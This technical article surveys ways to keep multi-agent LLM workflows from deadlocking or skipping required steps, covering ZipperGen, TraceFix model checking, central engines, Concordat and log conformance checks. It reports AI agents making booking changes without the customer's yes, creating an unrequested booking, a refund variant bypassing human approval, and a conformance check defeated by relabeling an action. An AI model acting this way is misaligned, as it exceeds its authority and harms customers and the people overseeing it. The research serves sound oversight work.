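The researchers fine-tuned five open models on 10,800 pairs of types and variants, and tested them on 100 other types. The two tests raised the share of the main model's well-formed variants that were valid from 60.4% to 99.2%. Across the five models, the rate with the tests was 95.6–99.5%. The remaining variants aren't necessarily wrong, because the program that measured validity also rejects some correct ones. The tests roughly tripled the number of tokens used, which seems reasonable given the increase in validity.

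Without fine-tuning, GPT-5.5 produced variants for only 18 of the 100 types and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for only 4, although nearly all their well-formed variants were valid. The low coverage may be partly due to the prompts, which were written for the fine-tuned models and used an unusual notation.

A safe substitute can still defeat the purpose of a workflow. Suppose a reviewer's type is to receive a plan and then send "approve" or "reject". The substitution rules allow an agent to send before it receives, and to send fewer kinds of message than the type lists. A reviewer that sends "approve" first and reads the plan afterwards is therefore a safe substitute. Every message arrives and no agent gets stuck, but the review is worthless because the verdict doesn't depend on the plan. A team that replaces a reviewer needs an extra rule that the verdict must come after the plan.

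### When the agents belong to different teams

All these guarantees hold only if each participant runs its generated part or behaves as its type prescribes. ZipperGen's software runs all the parts itself, with one thread per participant and FIFO queues between them. This is convenient for one developer using several models, but three companies would each have to run their own part and connect the parts over a network that keeps messages in order.

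The generated part would then be an ordinary program that calls the language model only for particular actions, so Drafter's model could not bypass Checker by choosing another message. But ZipperGen doesn't check what happens inside an action. If an action gave the model access to email, the model could still send Publisher the text that way, so developers need to keep such tools out of the actions.

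If a company insists on running its own program instead of the generated one, the others can put a monitor between that program and their own agents. *Concordat* notes that monitors can enforce a session type on an untrusted participant, and Bollig and colleagues suggest, as future work, deriving monitors from the global workflow. A monitor could block Drafter's text to Publisher, but it couldn't supply a message that Drafter fails to send. Choreographic programming generally assumes that participants cooperate, as *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) points out, but companies with conflicting interests may not.

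A cooperative participant can also stop responding. If a call to a language model never returns, every participant that needs its result, or a decision based on it, keeps waiting. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes that every action can be completed. Bollig and colleagues leave time limits to future work. A developer could wrap the call in a program that returns "no answer" after ten minutes, and add a branch for that case. The other participants would then learn of the failure through control messages. This helps only if the wrapping program is still running, because if the owner's computer fails, its control messages never arrive.

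Control messages also spread bad decisions as reliably as good ones. If Planner wrongly decides that a plan needs no review, Reviewer and Orchestrator receive "false" and act accordingly, and the run still follows the workflow correctly. ZipperGen rightly limits its claim of deadlock freedom to "the coordination layer". Somebody still has to decide which steps the workflow should require and who should own each choice, and researchers have paid less attention to this than to testing. Of the 355 papers on building agents in the main analysis of *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), 215 deal with testing and assurance, but only 26 with establishing what an agent should do.

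## Model-checking a coordination plan before agents run it

ZipperGen prevents deadlocks by limiting what a developer can write. The alternative is to allow any plan, search it for faults and repair them. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this for groups of LLM agents. A language model writes the plan, and a model checker, a program that explores every state the plan can reach, looks for a run in which the plan fails. These plans can include locks as well as messages, so the search also covers deadlocks over shared resources.

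### From a task description to a checked plan

The designer model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiments, receives a task description in ordinary language that names the participants and what they share, but not who should act when. The model first declares a topology, which lists the agents, locks and channels. A lock lets only one agent at a time use a shared resource, such as a code repository. Each channel is a FIFO queue with a fixed list of message labels. A simple program then rejects topologies with obvious mistakes, such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.

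Next, the model writes each agent's coordination steps in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary program code. A translator converts them into TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and transitions. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, then explores every interleaving, meaning every order in which the steps of different agents can occur. It checks four main properties:

- Two agents never hold the same lock.
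- The agents never reach a state where the workflow is unfinished and nobody can move.
- No lock is still held when the workflow ends.
- No message is still unread when the workflow ends.

If one of them fails, TLC returns a counterexample, the exact sequence of steps that leads to the failure. The designer model uses it to edit the agents' steps, but not the topology, and TLC searches again. Once a plan passes, TraceFix copies each agent's steps word for word into that agent's prompt. A monitor checks the agents against the topology while they run.

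### A model's decision as an either/or

In PlusCal, an either/or branch can represent a decision that a language model might make either way. In the publishing workflow, Checker's part would look roughly like this:

```
Checker receives "draft"
either
    Checker sends "cleared" to Publisher
or
    Checker sends "revise" to Drafter
```

TLC explores both branches, combined with everything the other agents might be doing. The branches have no probabilities, so TLC checks one that the model takes once in a thousand runs as thoroughly as the usual one. But the plan has to list every option, because TLC explores only the ones listed.

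An either/or in PlusCal can cause a deadlock when an agent uses it to wait for messages. If the agent chooses a branch in one step and receives its message in a later one, it commits to one message too early, as the guessing booking system did. Separating these steps caused seven of the 20 deadlocks that TLC found across the benchmark. Combining them fixed the problem, because the agent could then take only a branch whose message had arrived.

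### Two repairs

In one task, three developers work on features at the same time. A reviewer approves their changes, and a build runner tests them. The first plan contained a circular wait over two locks:

| Event | Repository | Build server |
|---|---|---|
| Developer locks the repository | developer | free |
| Build runner locks the build server | developer | build runner |
| Developer requests the build server | developer | build runner, developer waits |
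| Build runner requests the repository | developer, build runner waits | build runner, developer waits |

In the repaired plan, the developer uses only the repository lock and the build runner uses only the build server lock. Neither holds one lock while waiting for the other, so they can't deadlock. Dijkstra's remedy, a fixed order for taking the locks, would also have worked. Which repair is better depends on whether the repository has to stay locked during the build. If it does, separating the locks could let someone change the code before the build runner tests it. TLC can't show which repair is better, because both satisfy all four properties.

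The same plan also had a reviewer that left too early:

```
repeat until the reviewer has approved three times
    the reviewer receives a review request
    the reviewer sends "approved" or "revise"
the reviewer stops
```

Three approvals may not be enough for three developers. A developer whose approved change fails in the build has to fix it and request another review. If the reviewer has already stopped after three approvals, nobody reads the request and the developer waits forever. The reviewer can also stop before approving anything from the third developer, if one developer needs two approvals and another gets one.

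The repair replaces the count with a record of which developers have finished. Each developer sends "review_done" when it needs no more reviews, and the reviewer stops after receiving this message from all three. The fault would not have appeared in tests where every build succeeds.

Six of the 20 deadlocks occurred because a coordinator stopped while other agents still needed it. In a task to write a survey paper, a data analyst stopped after serving each researcher once. The reviewer then sent one section back, and its author requested new figures from the analyst, which had already stopped. The author waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the author and the editor for the reviewer. TLC's counterexample had 97 steps, and few people would have found it by reading the plan.

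### Results for 48 plans

The benchmark has 16 scenarios, each at three levels of difficulty, and most tasks have three to seven agents. Thirty of the 48 plans (62.5%) passed on the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 easy ones but only four of the 16 hard ones. The others passed after one to four repairs. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repair attempts, searches that took too long prompted five, syntax errors three, and an unread message one.

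All nine tasks that used only locks passed without repair, even dining philosophers with seven seats, for which Claude planned a fixed order for picking up forks. Language models often deadlocked on this puzzle in DPBench, where each philosopher decided for itself instead of following one model's plan for the whole table. Every plan that needed a repair involved channels, so messages seem harder to plan than locks.

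TLC checked each of the final plans in less than 60 seconds, and usually in less than one second, although the largest had 7.7 million states. These times make checking look slightly faster than it is, because the designer model simplified the plan or allowed fewer messages in a channel when a search took too long. When Xia and colleagues later rechecked five hard tasks, the check for one of them, about a factory with shared machines, didn't finish in five minutes even with the standard limit of three messages per channel.

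Designing and checking a plan took about ten minutes on average and cost $4.33. A team that runs the same workflow many times has to do this only once.

### What happened when agents followed the plans

Xia and colleagues then ran all 48 tasks in simulation with two small models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. They compared four architectures with zero, one or two injected faults, such as a failed build, and ran each combination three times, for 3,456 runs in all.

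- **Monitored:** agents have the plan in their prompts, and the monitor rejects any message or lock request outside the topology.
- **Prompt only:** agents have the same prompts and tools, but nothing checks their actions against the topology.
- **Mediator:** a central component handles all locks and messages for the agents, so they can't break the rules.
- **Chat only:** agents have a shared chat room and no plan, locks or channels.

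GPT-5 mini achieved the following results, with 432 runs per architecture.

| Architecture | Met every objective | Average share of objectives met | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 81.5% | 89.4% | 8.8% |
| Prompt only | 69.7% | 86.2% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 44.7% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Chat only | 29.3% | 75.0% | 32.6% |

The monitor alone accounts for the difference between the top two rows. It rejected about three operations per run, and agents stalled less than half as often with it. (The project page by Xia and colleagues claims that monitored agents did at least as well as the others on every metric, but the mediator had about half as many stalls.)

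With the weaker GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitored and mediated agents, and by 30 to 36 points for the others. Xia and colleagues credit the verified plan for the smaller drop. But the prompt-only agents had instructions from the same plan, so the result is better evidence for enforcing a plan than for verifying it.

In a more direct test of verification, monitored agents ran two versions of the plan for each of 15 tasks, one that had passed TLC and one that had failed. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1% of runs with the failed plans (about 42 of 135) and 14.1% of runs with the verified plans (about 19 of 135). Agents met an average of 72.6% of objectives with the failed plans and 82.1% with the verified ones. The gap was smallest without injected faults, which makes sense because many of the planning errors matter only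 when an agent has to retry.

This is good evidence that the repairs helped, but runs of the same task aren't independent, so the size of the effect is less certain than it would be with 270 independent runs. The evidence also applies only to tasks with a failed plan to compare, since the search didn't change the 30 plans that passed immediately.

The task with the developers and the reviewer was one of the 15, and neither the verified plan nor the failed one stalled in any of its nine runs. Agents with the verified plan always met every objective, while those with the failed plan averaged 79.2% with one injected fault and 70.8% with two. The test runs didn't reveal the deadlock that TLC found by searching, perhaps because the circular wait needs unusual timing or because the agents departed from their faulty instructions.

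### Why verified plans still stall

TLC checks a program, but the agents receive it as text in a prompt, and a language model can skip a step, take two steps in the wrong order or stop early. The monitor catches only some of these errors, because it checks channels, labels and locks but not the order of steps. In the publishing workflow, it would reject a text sent from Drafter to Publisher if the plan had no such channel, but it would accept "published" from Publisher before Checker had seen a draft, because the channel and label are valid.

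A repaired fault can return because repairs don't change the topology. The developer may still have permission to lock the build server. If it tries to do so while holding the repository, and the build runner tries to lock the repository while holding the build server, the monitor won't prevent them from waiting on each other. Monitored agents still stalled in 8.8% of runs, which Xia and colleagues attribute to departures from the planned order.

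One proposal is to extend the monitor to track each agent's current step, so that it can reject an operation that comes too early. Software could also give the model only the tools that its current step allows. Neither change would help if an agent forgot to send a message that others were waiting for. That can't happen in ZipperGen, because its generated programs send the messages.

### What the search leaves out

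TraceFix doesn't check for livelock because it checks only safety properties, which roughly mean that something bad never happens. Ruling out livelock takes a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually (Wayne 2026, *What TLA+ can and can't check*). TLA+ can express both kinds, but Xia and colleagues deliberately left liveness out. A reviewer may legitimately reject a text any number of times, so requiring every run to end would rule out correct plans.

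A weaker requirement, that the workflow can always still finish, would solve this problem. Xavier and colleagues test this in workflow graphs by searching backwards from the exits to find steps that can't reach one. Wayne points out that TLA+ can't directly express that something is possible. A designer could instead assume that Checker eventually approves and require the workflow to end, but someone would have to choose a reasonable assumption for every loop.

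Endless loops are probably common enough to justify checking for them. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) counted 33 retry loops and only nine hangs in a collection of issue reports about agent software. Most of the loops occurred in two coding tools, so the counts are weak evidence of how often groups of agents get stuck. TraceFix's results don't separate livelocks from deadlocks.

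The search also doesn't check the quality of the work or whether the plan includes the right steps. If the designer model left out the reviewer, the plan would have fewer ways to deadlock and might pass more easily. A rule against this is easy to write in TLA+, for example that in every state, Checker has cleared any text that is online. But somebody has to write such rules for each task, and language models have been unreliable at that. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. TraceFix's four properties avoid this difficulty because they are the same for every task, but its plans are also translated from ordinary language, so they could have the wrong meaning too.

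The check also limits how many messages can queue, because no algorithm could check every plan if queues were unlimited. TLC allows three messages per channel by default, and Xia and colleagues claim nothing about behaviour beyond that. The limit may matter less than it seems, because they count any run that would exceed it as a violation, so a plan that passes should never need a longer queue. Four of the five hard tasks they rechecked also passed with limits of five and seven.

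Simplified plans are more worrying. When a search took too long, the designer sometimes removed retries from the model but kept them in the simulation, so the agents could do things that TLC had never checked. In the paired comparison, verification had mixed effects on tasks whose first plan had failed for this reason.

A mathematical proof could cover queues of any length. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (Helwer, 2026) notes that people can now pay AI companies for a decent chance of an automatically generated proof that their system is correct. Such a proof would also avoid relying on TLC. *Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, 2026) reports that developers were still finding non-trivial bugs in TLC early in 2026. But the proof would cover only the plan, which the agents would still receive as a prompt and might not follow.

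### The case for a central engine

A simpler answer is to avoid independent agents. Xia and colleagues themselves say that central workflow engines avoid many of these hazards by construction. With an engine, the publishing workflow becomes a short program that calls Drafter, gives the text to Checker, returns to Drafter if the verdict is "revise", and otherwise calls Publisher. Agents never wait for each other, so they can't form a circular wait. If Drafter's only output is the text it returns to the engine, it also can't bypass Checker.

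*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest form of this argument, that a program should control the workflow and call the language model only where a step needs judgement. Loops, branches and the order of steps have to be exactly right. Ordinary programs guarantee that, whereas a model controlling them could make a mistake at every decision. If a model chose the right next step 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete only 37% of 100-step runs without an error. A better model makes fewer errors, but longer tasks give it more chances to make them. This objection also applies to TraceFix, because its agents carry out the plan themselves.

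Qi and colleagues built a computer-operating agent this way. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 86.8% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark within 15 steps, while the leaderboard entry for the same model reached 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two systems may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that fixed control flow doesn't have to reduce performance.

Microsoft's *Conductor* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of agents. A developer lists the agents and the routes between them in a file, and no language model chooses the route. The engine limits iterations and running time, so it can stop a livelock that TraceFix wouldn't check for. It can also report unreachable agents before anything runs.

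### What a central engine costs

Central workflows can stall too. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 783 workflow bugs in reports about 13 frameworks, and "stalled and runaway workflows" was one of its six categories. In one example, an analysis step and a verification step always led to each other, and the framework accepted the graph without an error. One loop of this kind ran up a $47,000 bill in a run that should have cost less than $50. Parallel branches can also overwrite each other's results. The engine may be faulty as well. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) studied 409 fixed bugs, including some that made steps run in an unexpected order.

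These faults are easier to find than faults between independent agents, because the whole workflow is in one place. Chen and colleagues' tool found 84% of the bugs in their benchmark, and 91% of its reports were correct. Unlike a conformance check on a choreography, it didn't need a separate model of each agent's part.

Lost flexibility is a more serious drawback. TraceFix's mediator had the fewest stalls, but its agents met every objective in only 44.7% of runs because it couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. A better engine would have a branch for such failures, so this result doesn't count against central control in general. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) provides a fairer comparison, in which the same models translated old programs using the same tools. A fixed sequence of steps used up to 3.5 times fewer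 tokens and gave slightly better average and worst-case accuracy. But more translations passed every test when the model controlled the sequence (90.6–93.7%, compared with 87.2–91.0%).

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, also found advantages to both central coordination and direct communication between agents. By their measure, errors grew by a factor of 4.4 under a central coordinator and 17.2 among agents that worked in isolation. Agents that communicated directly did better than a single agent at browsing the web. On tasks that required strictly sequential planning, every multi-agent design did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, so some workflows may not need several agents.

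Xia and colleagues recommend a central graph when the steps are known in advance and agents don't compete for anything. If agents only edit files, each can work on its own copy. Their own approach is for cases where several agents need something that can't be copied, such as a laboratory instrument. Qi and colleagues, like Microsoft, accept that a language model may be the better coordinator for exploratory tasks whose structure isn't known beforehand. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* notes that a central coordinator can become a bottleneck, and that the whole workflow may stop if it fails.

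### When no party can run the engine

An engine needs an operator, who can see what passes through it and change the routes. Competing companies may not agree on who that should be. If each company runs its own engine, the engines have to exchange messages and can deadlock just as agents can.

TraceFix has not solved this problem either, because one team controlled the plan, all the prompts, the monitor and the locks in its experiments. The search itself requires much less cooperation. Companies could agree on a plan and have TLC search it before anyone builds an agent. They would have to reveal which messages each agent can send and which decisions it can make, but not its model, prompt or data.

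Each company could then run its own monitor on incoming messages, because the monitor needs only the channel and label of each message. Locks are harder to share, because someone has to run the software that grants them. The natural choice is whoever owns the resource the lock protects, but the other companies then have to trust the owner to grant the lock fairly.

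## An airline agent that acts without the customer's yes

DPBench and TraceFix counted stalled runs. Milad Sikaroudi's *Concordat* describes an experiment on skipped steps. An airline's customer-service agent must get the customer's "yes" before it changes a booking, but the customers are too impatient to give it.

### Fifty tasks and an impatient customer

The 50 tasks come from τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark by the company Sierra for customer service agents that must follow written rules. A language model plays the customer according to a scenario. The agent can look up and change bookings in a simulated database, and its prompt contains the airline's policy. The agent passes a task if the database ends in the expected state and the customer has received the required information.

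The policy requires the agent to "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)" before any change. The benchmark's customers normally say yes when asked, so Sikaroudi added an instruction to every scenario that tells the customer to push back the first time the agent asks them to confirm a change. The customer doesn't say yes, but replies with something like "just do it and stop asking". If the agent asks again about the same change, the customer says yes, so the agent can complete every task within the rules by asking twice.

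Two agents served these customers. One was τ-bench's standard agent, which always has all its tools. The other was the same agent under a protocol with two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". This second agent could look things up in either state but change the database only in "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the agent to "confirmed", and any other customer message moved it back to "chatting".

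| Model | Agent | Runs passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Unconfirmed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

The Haiku figures combine three rounds of the 50 tasks and exclude the runs that an API quota cut short. The difference in violations is far too large to be due to chance, but neither difference in task success is statistically significant.

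The rule protected the customer in one GPT-4.1 run. A customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights answered the request for confirmation with "just do it". The standard agent then created a booking nobody had asked for, changed the original one too, and failed the task. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, described the change again, and made the one correct change once the customer said yes.

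### Full marks without a yes

Most violations did less visible damage. In the first round with Haiku, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks. Eight of these still received full marks because the score depends on the final database, which looks the same whether or not the customer agreed. The skipped check in the publishing workflow didn't show in the final state either.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found many more successes of this kind on τ-bench. They had GPT-5 check successful runs by three models for violations, and it found them in 27% of GPT-5's successes and up to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's. They reviewed the 131 airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. Their count includes false statements about prices and policies, so skipped steps account for only part of it.

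With cooperative customers, neither agent in Sikaroudi's experiment broke the rule, so a team that tested only with such customers would have found nothing wrong with the standard agent. Haiku passed 44 of the 50 tasks with either agent, and the standard agent made every change directly after an explicit yes. Claude Opus 5.5 also made no unconfirmed changes in the 20 tasks it completed. These runs used a looser test that also accepted phrases such as "go ahead". By the strict test, one of the Concordat agent's changes would count as unconfirmed.

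Weaker models break the rule even without pressure. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested the open model gemma-4-26B with ordinary customers on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. If every change to the database needs its own yes, 234 of the model's 353 changes (66.3%) broke at least one of 16 policy rules, most often the rule about confirmation. If one yes can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the share falls to 36.8%. The policy's wording allows both readings, so whoever writes a protocol has to choose between them.

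### Offering only the tools that are legal now

In Concordat, a Python library, a developer writes the agent as a class and labels each tool with the state in which it is allowed and the state or states it leads to. From these labels, the library builds a protocol *P* = (*S*, *A*, *s*₀, *F*, *δ*), where *S* is a finite set of states, *A* a finite set of actions, *s*₀ the initial state and *F* the set of final states. The function *δ* gives the states that an action can lead to from a given state. If there are several, a tool's result or a person's decision determines the next state while the agent runs.

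The library accepts a protocol only if it meets five conditions:

- It has at least one final state.
- Final states allow no actions.
- Every action that a state allows leads to at least one state.
- The agent can reach every state from the initial one.
- The agent can reach a final state from every state.

The last condition rules out dead ends by requiring that finishing always remain possible, which is the property that TLA+ can't express directly. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish, since a customer who never says yes can keep it in "chatting" until its budget of tokens or tool calls runs out.

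Without a check of this kind, the rules meant to control an agent can cause a deadlock. Yu and colleagues had a language model translate written policies into rules that block tool calls. One instruction was to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until then, including the two that authenticate the customer. Their compiler finds and repairs this fault, but it examines each rule separately, so two rules can both pass and still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

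While a Concordat agent runs, the library gives the model only the tools that are legal in the current state with each request. It turns off parallel tool calls, because the first of two simultaneous calls might make the second illegal. If the model calls a missing tool anyway, the library returns an error and doesn't run the tool. That rarely happened. In the first round with Haiku under pressure, the model tried to make a change before the customer said yes only once. Withholding tools did cause a problem in the first live test, where a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was gone. The prompt now explains that the tools change from step to step.

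In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested whether telling a model which steps are allowed is enough to prevent errors. In their simulated projects, an agent had to carry out each step exactly once, when asked and not before its prerequisites. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of ten-step projects without any error from the conversation alone. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and an explicit instruction on every turn raised it to 84%. When software also refused the wrong actions, the model completed 98% without error. With reasoning switched on, it managed 80% from the conversation alone, and adding refusals to the instructions no longer made a significant difference. Enforcement therefore helps most with models that often get the state wrong.

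### A refund agent that skips the approval

Teams often adapt an existing agent instead of writing a new one, and an adaptation can remove a safeguard by accident. Concordat therefore compares each modified agent with its parent. The paper's example is a refund agent with this protocol:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | verify identity | verified or denied |
| verified | propose refund | awaiting approval |
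| awaiting approval | a person decides | refunded or denied |

A variant called FastRefundAgent adds an action, "instant refund", which leads straight to "refunded". To find the problem, the library explores the variant's protocol and tracks which states the parent could be in after the same actions. If the variant takes one of the parent's actions, the parent must allow it at that point, and the library updates the parent's possible states. If the variant takes an action of its own, those states stay the same. Whenever the variant enters a state that also exists in the parent, that state must be among the parent's possible states. The table adds a harmless extra action, "check history", for comparison.

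| The variant's actions so far | Its state | Possible states of the parent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | start | start | match |
| verify identity | verified | verified or denied | match |
| verify identity, check history | verified | verified | match |
| instant refund | refunded | start | mismatch |

The library rejects the variant as soon as Python loads the class, before the agent has handled any customers. The error message shows the skipped step and the route that the parent requires: verify the identity, propose the refund, and get the approval. This is a conformance check on models, like the one for the travel-booking process, but it checks against the parent's protocol instead of a choreography.

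Comparing only the actions would have missed the fault. With "instant refund" hidden, no actions remain, so the trace relation would pass, as it did for the bypass in the publishing workflow when the agreement ended with "cleared". Concordat detects the shortcut because both agents have a state named "refunded".

That also makes the check easy to defeat. If the developer labels "instant refund" as an action that leads from "start" back to "start", the variant now passes under the definition, even though the tool may pay out money every time the model calls it. The library compares labels, not what the code does. It does require that a decision reserved for a person stays that way, so a variant can't let the model approve its own refunds.

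### What the zero means

The most important limit is that the headline result, the Concordat agent's score of zero violations, was guaranteed because Sikaroudi used the same keyword test to unlock the tools and to count violations. The informative evidence is the standard agent's violations. Sikaroudi read the customer's last message before 49 of them, and in 47 the customer pushed back or confirmed nothing. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead", which arguably counts as consent.

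Yu and colleagues avoided this circularity by measuring violations with hand-written rules that their gate didn't use. With the gate, three of the agent's 116 changes broke a rule, compared with 234 of 353 without it. The agent made far fewer changes because the gate refused 226 attempts, but its estimated chance of passing a task three times in a row still rose from 23% to 37%.

A keyword is also a poor test of consent. "Yes, but not that one" would unlock every tool that changes the database. So would a yes to a different question, such as whether the agent has the right email address, because the protocol doesn't record what the customer was asked. The protocol also omits the part of the rule that requires the agent to list the details first. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use. A more sophisticated language test would also make errors. When Zhang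 and colleagues reworded the requests in their projects, the model that matched requests to steps was still right about 98% of the time, but the share of error-free projects under enforcement fell from 100% to 78%, because one wrong match is enough to spoil a long task.

The finding about task success is weaker than the one about violations. With Haiku, 13 runs passed only with the standard agent and six passed only with the Concordat agent, so Concordat quite possibly lowers task success modestly. In 11 of those 13 runs, the standard agent had broken the rule, while the Concordat agent gave up after repeated refusals and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added instructions to keep asking politely. With these instructions, the GPT-4.1 Concordat agent transferred seven customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent, but no experiment compared the same model with and without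 the instructions.

The study covers one airline, two models and one kind of pressure, and its customers were simulated. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concluded that simulated customers on τ-bench are unreliable substitutes for real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which put people in the customer's role, also found that they behaved differently from simulated customers. Combinations of difficult behaviour may matter too. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini handled each kind of difficult behaviour well on its own but did much worse when one customer combined two.

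### From one agent to a chain

The same method could prevent the skipped check in the publishing workflow. Publisher's model would get the tool for putting a text online only after a "cleared" message from Checker, and Drafter's model would never get a tool for writing to Publisher. But Concordat's protocol describes only one agent, and two agents can each meet all five conditions and still deadlock, as Drafter and Publisher did over the missing text. Sikaroudi suggests deriving each agent's protocol from a global one, as multiparty session types do.

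Withholding tools from an agent can't make it send a message that others are waiting for, and neither can a monitor. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most errors that remained under enforcement were steps the agent had skipped. Budgets can also leave other agents waiting, as Drafter's private limit of five rounds did.

The inheritance check would have to become stricter, because it currently lets a variant drop some of its parent's options. A new version of Drafter that no longer reacts to "revise" would pass the check, but the workflow would deadlock the first time Checker sent that message.

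Research on business processes has long had a suitable check. Van der Aalst and Basten, in *Inheritance of Workflows*, proposed using inheritance to check changes to a workflow, and van der Aalst and Weske (2001), in *The P2P Approach to Interorganizational Workflows*, extended the idea to workflows shared by several companies. The companies agree on a public workflow and divide it among themselves, and each then builds a private version of its part. With the added tasks hidden, the private version must match the public part under branching bisimulation, which is slightly stricter than the bisimulation in the travel-booking example. A company may insert tasks, add loops or do extra work in parallel, but its version fails the check if a task bypasses a required one. If every private version passes, the combined workflow is free of deadlock and still follows the public one. No company has to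 show the others its private version. For LLM agents, each company would also need something like Concordat to keep its model within the version it had checked.

Something also has to keep track of the shared state. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to one runtime that serves all the agents. The runtime adds an agent's output to the shared state only after checking its format and source. A workflow can specify, for example, that only the reviewer may set the value "review passed" and that a person must confirm it. This rule would prevent Drafter from declaring its own text cleared. But the runtime is a central component, so the companies would again have to agree on who operates it.

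A chain of agents also separates the customer from the agent that makes the change. In the airline test, the agent receives the customer's yes directly. If one company's agent talks to the customer and another's makes the booking, the booking agent has only the first agent's report of the yes, and that first agent is a language model under the same pressure from an impatient customer. Yu and colleagues' gate relies only on tool results and the customer's own messages, never on an agent's claims. To follow that rule, the booking agent would need the customer's original message or a confirmation button that reports to it directly.

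## Finding missing steps in execution logs

Sikaroudi counted the airline agent's unconfirmed changes by searching the records of finished runs. This is a trace conformance check. Process mining, the analysis of records that business software produces, has general methods for such checks. With LLM agents, getting a log that contains the right evidence is often harder than comparing it with the expected steps.

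### Comparing a log with a process

Each event in an event log has an activity, a time and a case identifier, such as an order number, so an analyst can extract the trace of each case. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main ways to compare traces with a process model. Suppose the publishing agreement requires "draft", "check", "clear" and "publish", and the log of one run contains only "draft" and "publish".

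A rule-based method derives rules from the model and tests each one separately. This run breaks the rule that "check" must follow "draft". The result depends on which rules are tested, so a method that tested only whether "publish" follows "draft" would accept the run.

Token replay moves a token through the process diagram as it reads the log. If the log goes from "draft" to "publish" without "check", the token is still in front of "check" when the replay reaches "publish". The replay adds the missing token so it can continue, and the first token stays in front of "check" to the end. The added token and the leftover one show that the run skipped something, but the count would be the same whether it skipped one step or five in a row.

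An alignment names the missing steps. The method searches the model for the permitted run closest to the log and lines the two up:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | draft | – | – | publish |
| Closest permitted run | draft | check | clear | publish |

A step that appears only in the permitted run is a model move, and an event that appears only in the log is a log move. This alignment has two model moves. If each unmatched step costs 1, the cost is 2. The worst possible alignment would match nothing and cost 2 + 4 = 6, for the two events in the log and the four steps in the model. Fitness is 1 minus the ratio of these costs:

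1 − 2/(2 + 4) = 0.67

However, fitness is a poor measure for detecting deadlocks and skipped steps. A run that deadlocks after "draft", "check" and "clear" lacks only one step, so its fitness is 1 − 1/(3 + 4) = 0.86, which is higher than that of the unchecked publication. The method averages fitness over all runs in a log, so if Drafter bypasses Checker once in 200 runs and the other 199 are perfect, the average is 0.998. An analyst can weight a missing check more heavily, but it is simpler to look at the list of missing steps.

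### The same answer with and without the source

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) applies the rule-based method to the tool calls of LLM agents. In its opening example, an agent answers a question about a program's source code. In one run, it searches the code and reads a file before it answers. In another, it gives the same answer without calling any tool. Both runs pass a test of the final answer, but the second breaks three rules: the agent must search before it answers, it must read a file, and everything it cites must appear in a tool result.

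The rules use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and F means "eventually", so G(search → F cite) requires the agent to eventually follow every search with a citation. A rule can also apply to every value of a given kind in the log, such as every file the agent opened.

An ordering rule can easily be too weak to catch a skipped step. AgentLTL's basic ordering rule compares the first call of one tool with the first call of another. Suppose Checker rejects the first draft, and Drafter then sends the second one directly to Publisher. "Check before publish" still holds, because Checker's first call came before Publisher's. A better rule would require a clearance for each published version, but then the log has to record version numbers.

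Each rule has a weight. The compliance score is the weight of the unbroken rules divided by the weight of all rules, so it runs from 0 to 1. To measure it, Elkoussy and Perez wrote 12 procedures with loops, branches and lists, which take 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools do arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so a model can't answer from memory. A program carries out each task correctly and derives the rules from that run. Rules about the order and number of calls make up about 73% of the weight.

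Seven models each did 360 runs without enforcement, 360 with warnings and 360 with forced stops. With warnings, the software blocks a call that breaks a rule and returns the reason to the model, but lets the call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. With forced stops, the software ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Columns two to four cover the runs without enforcement.

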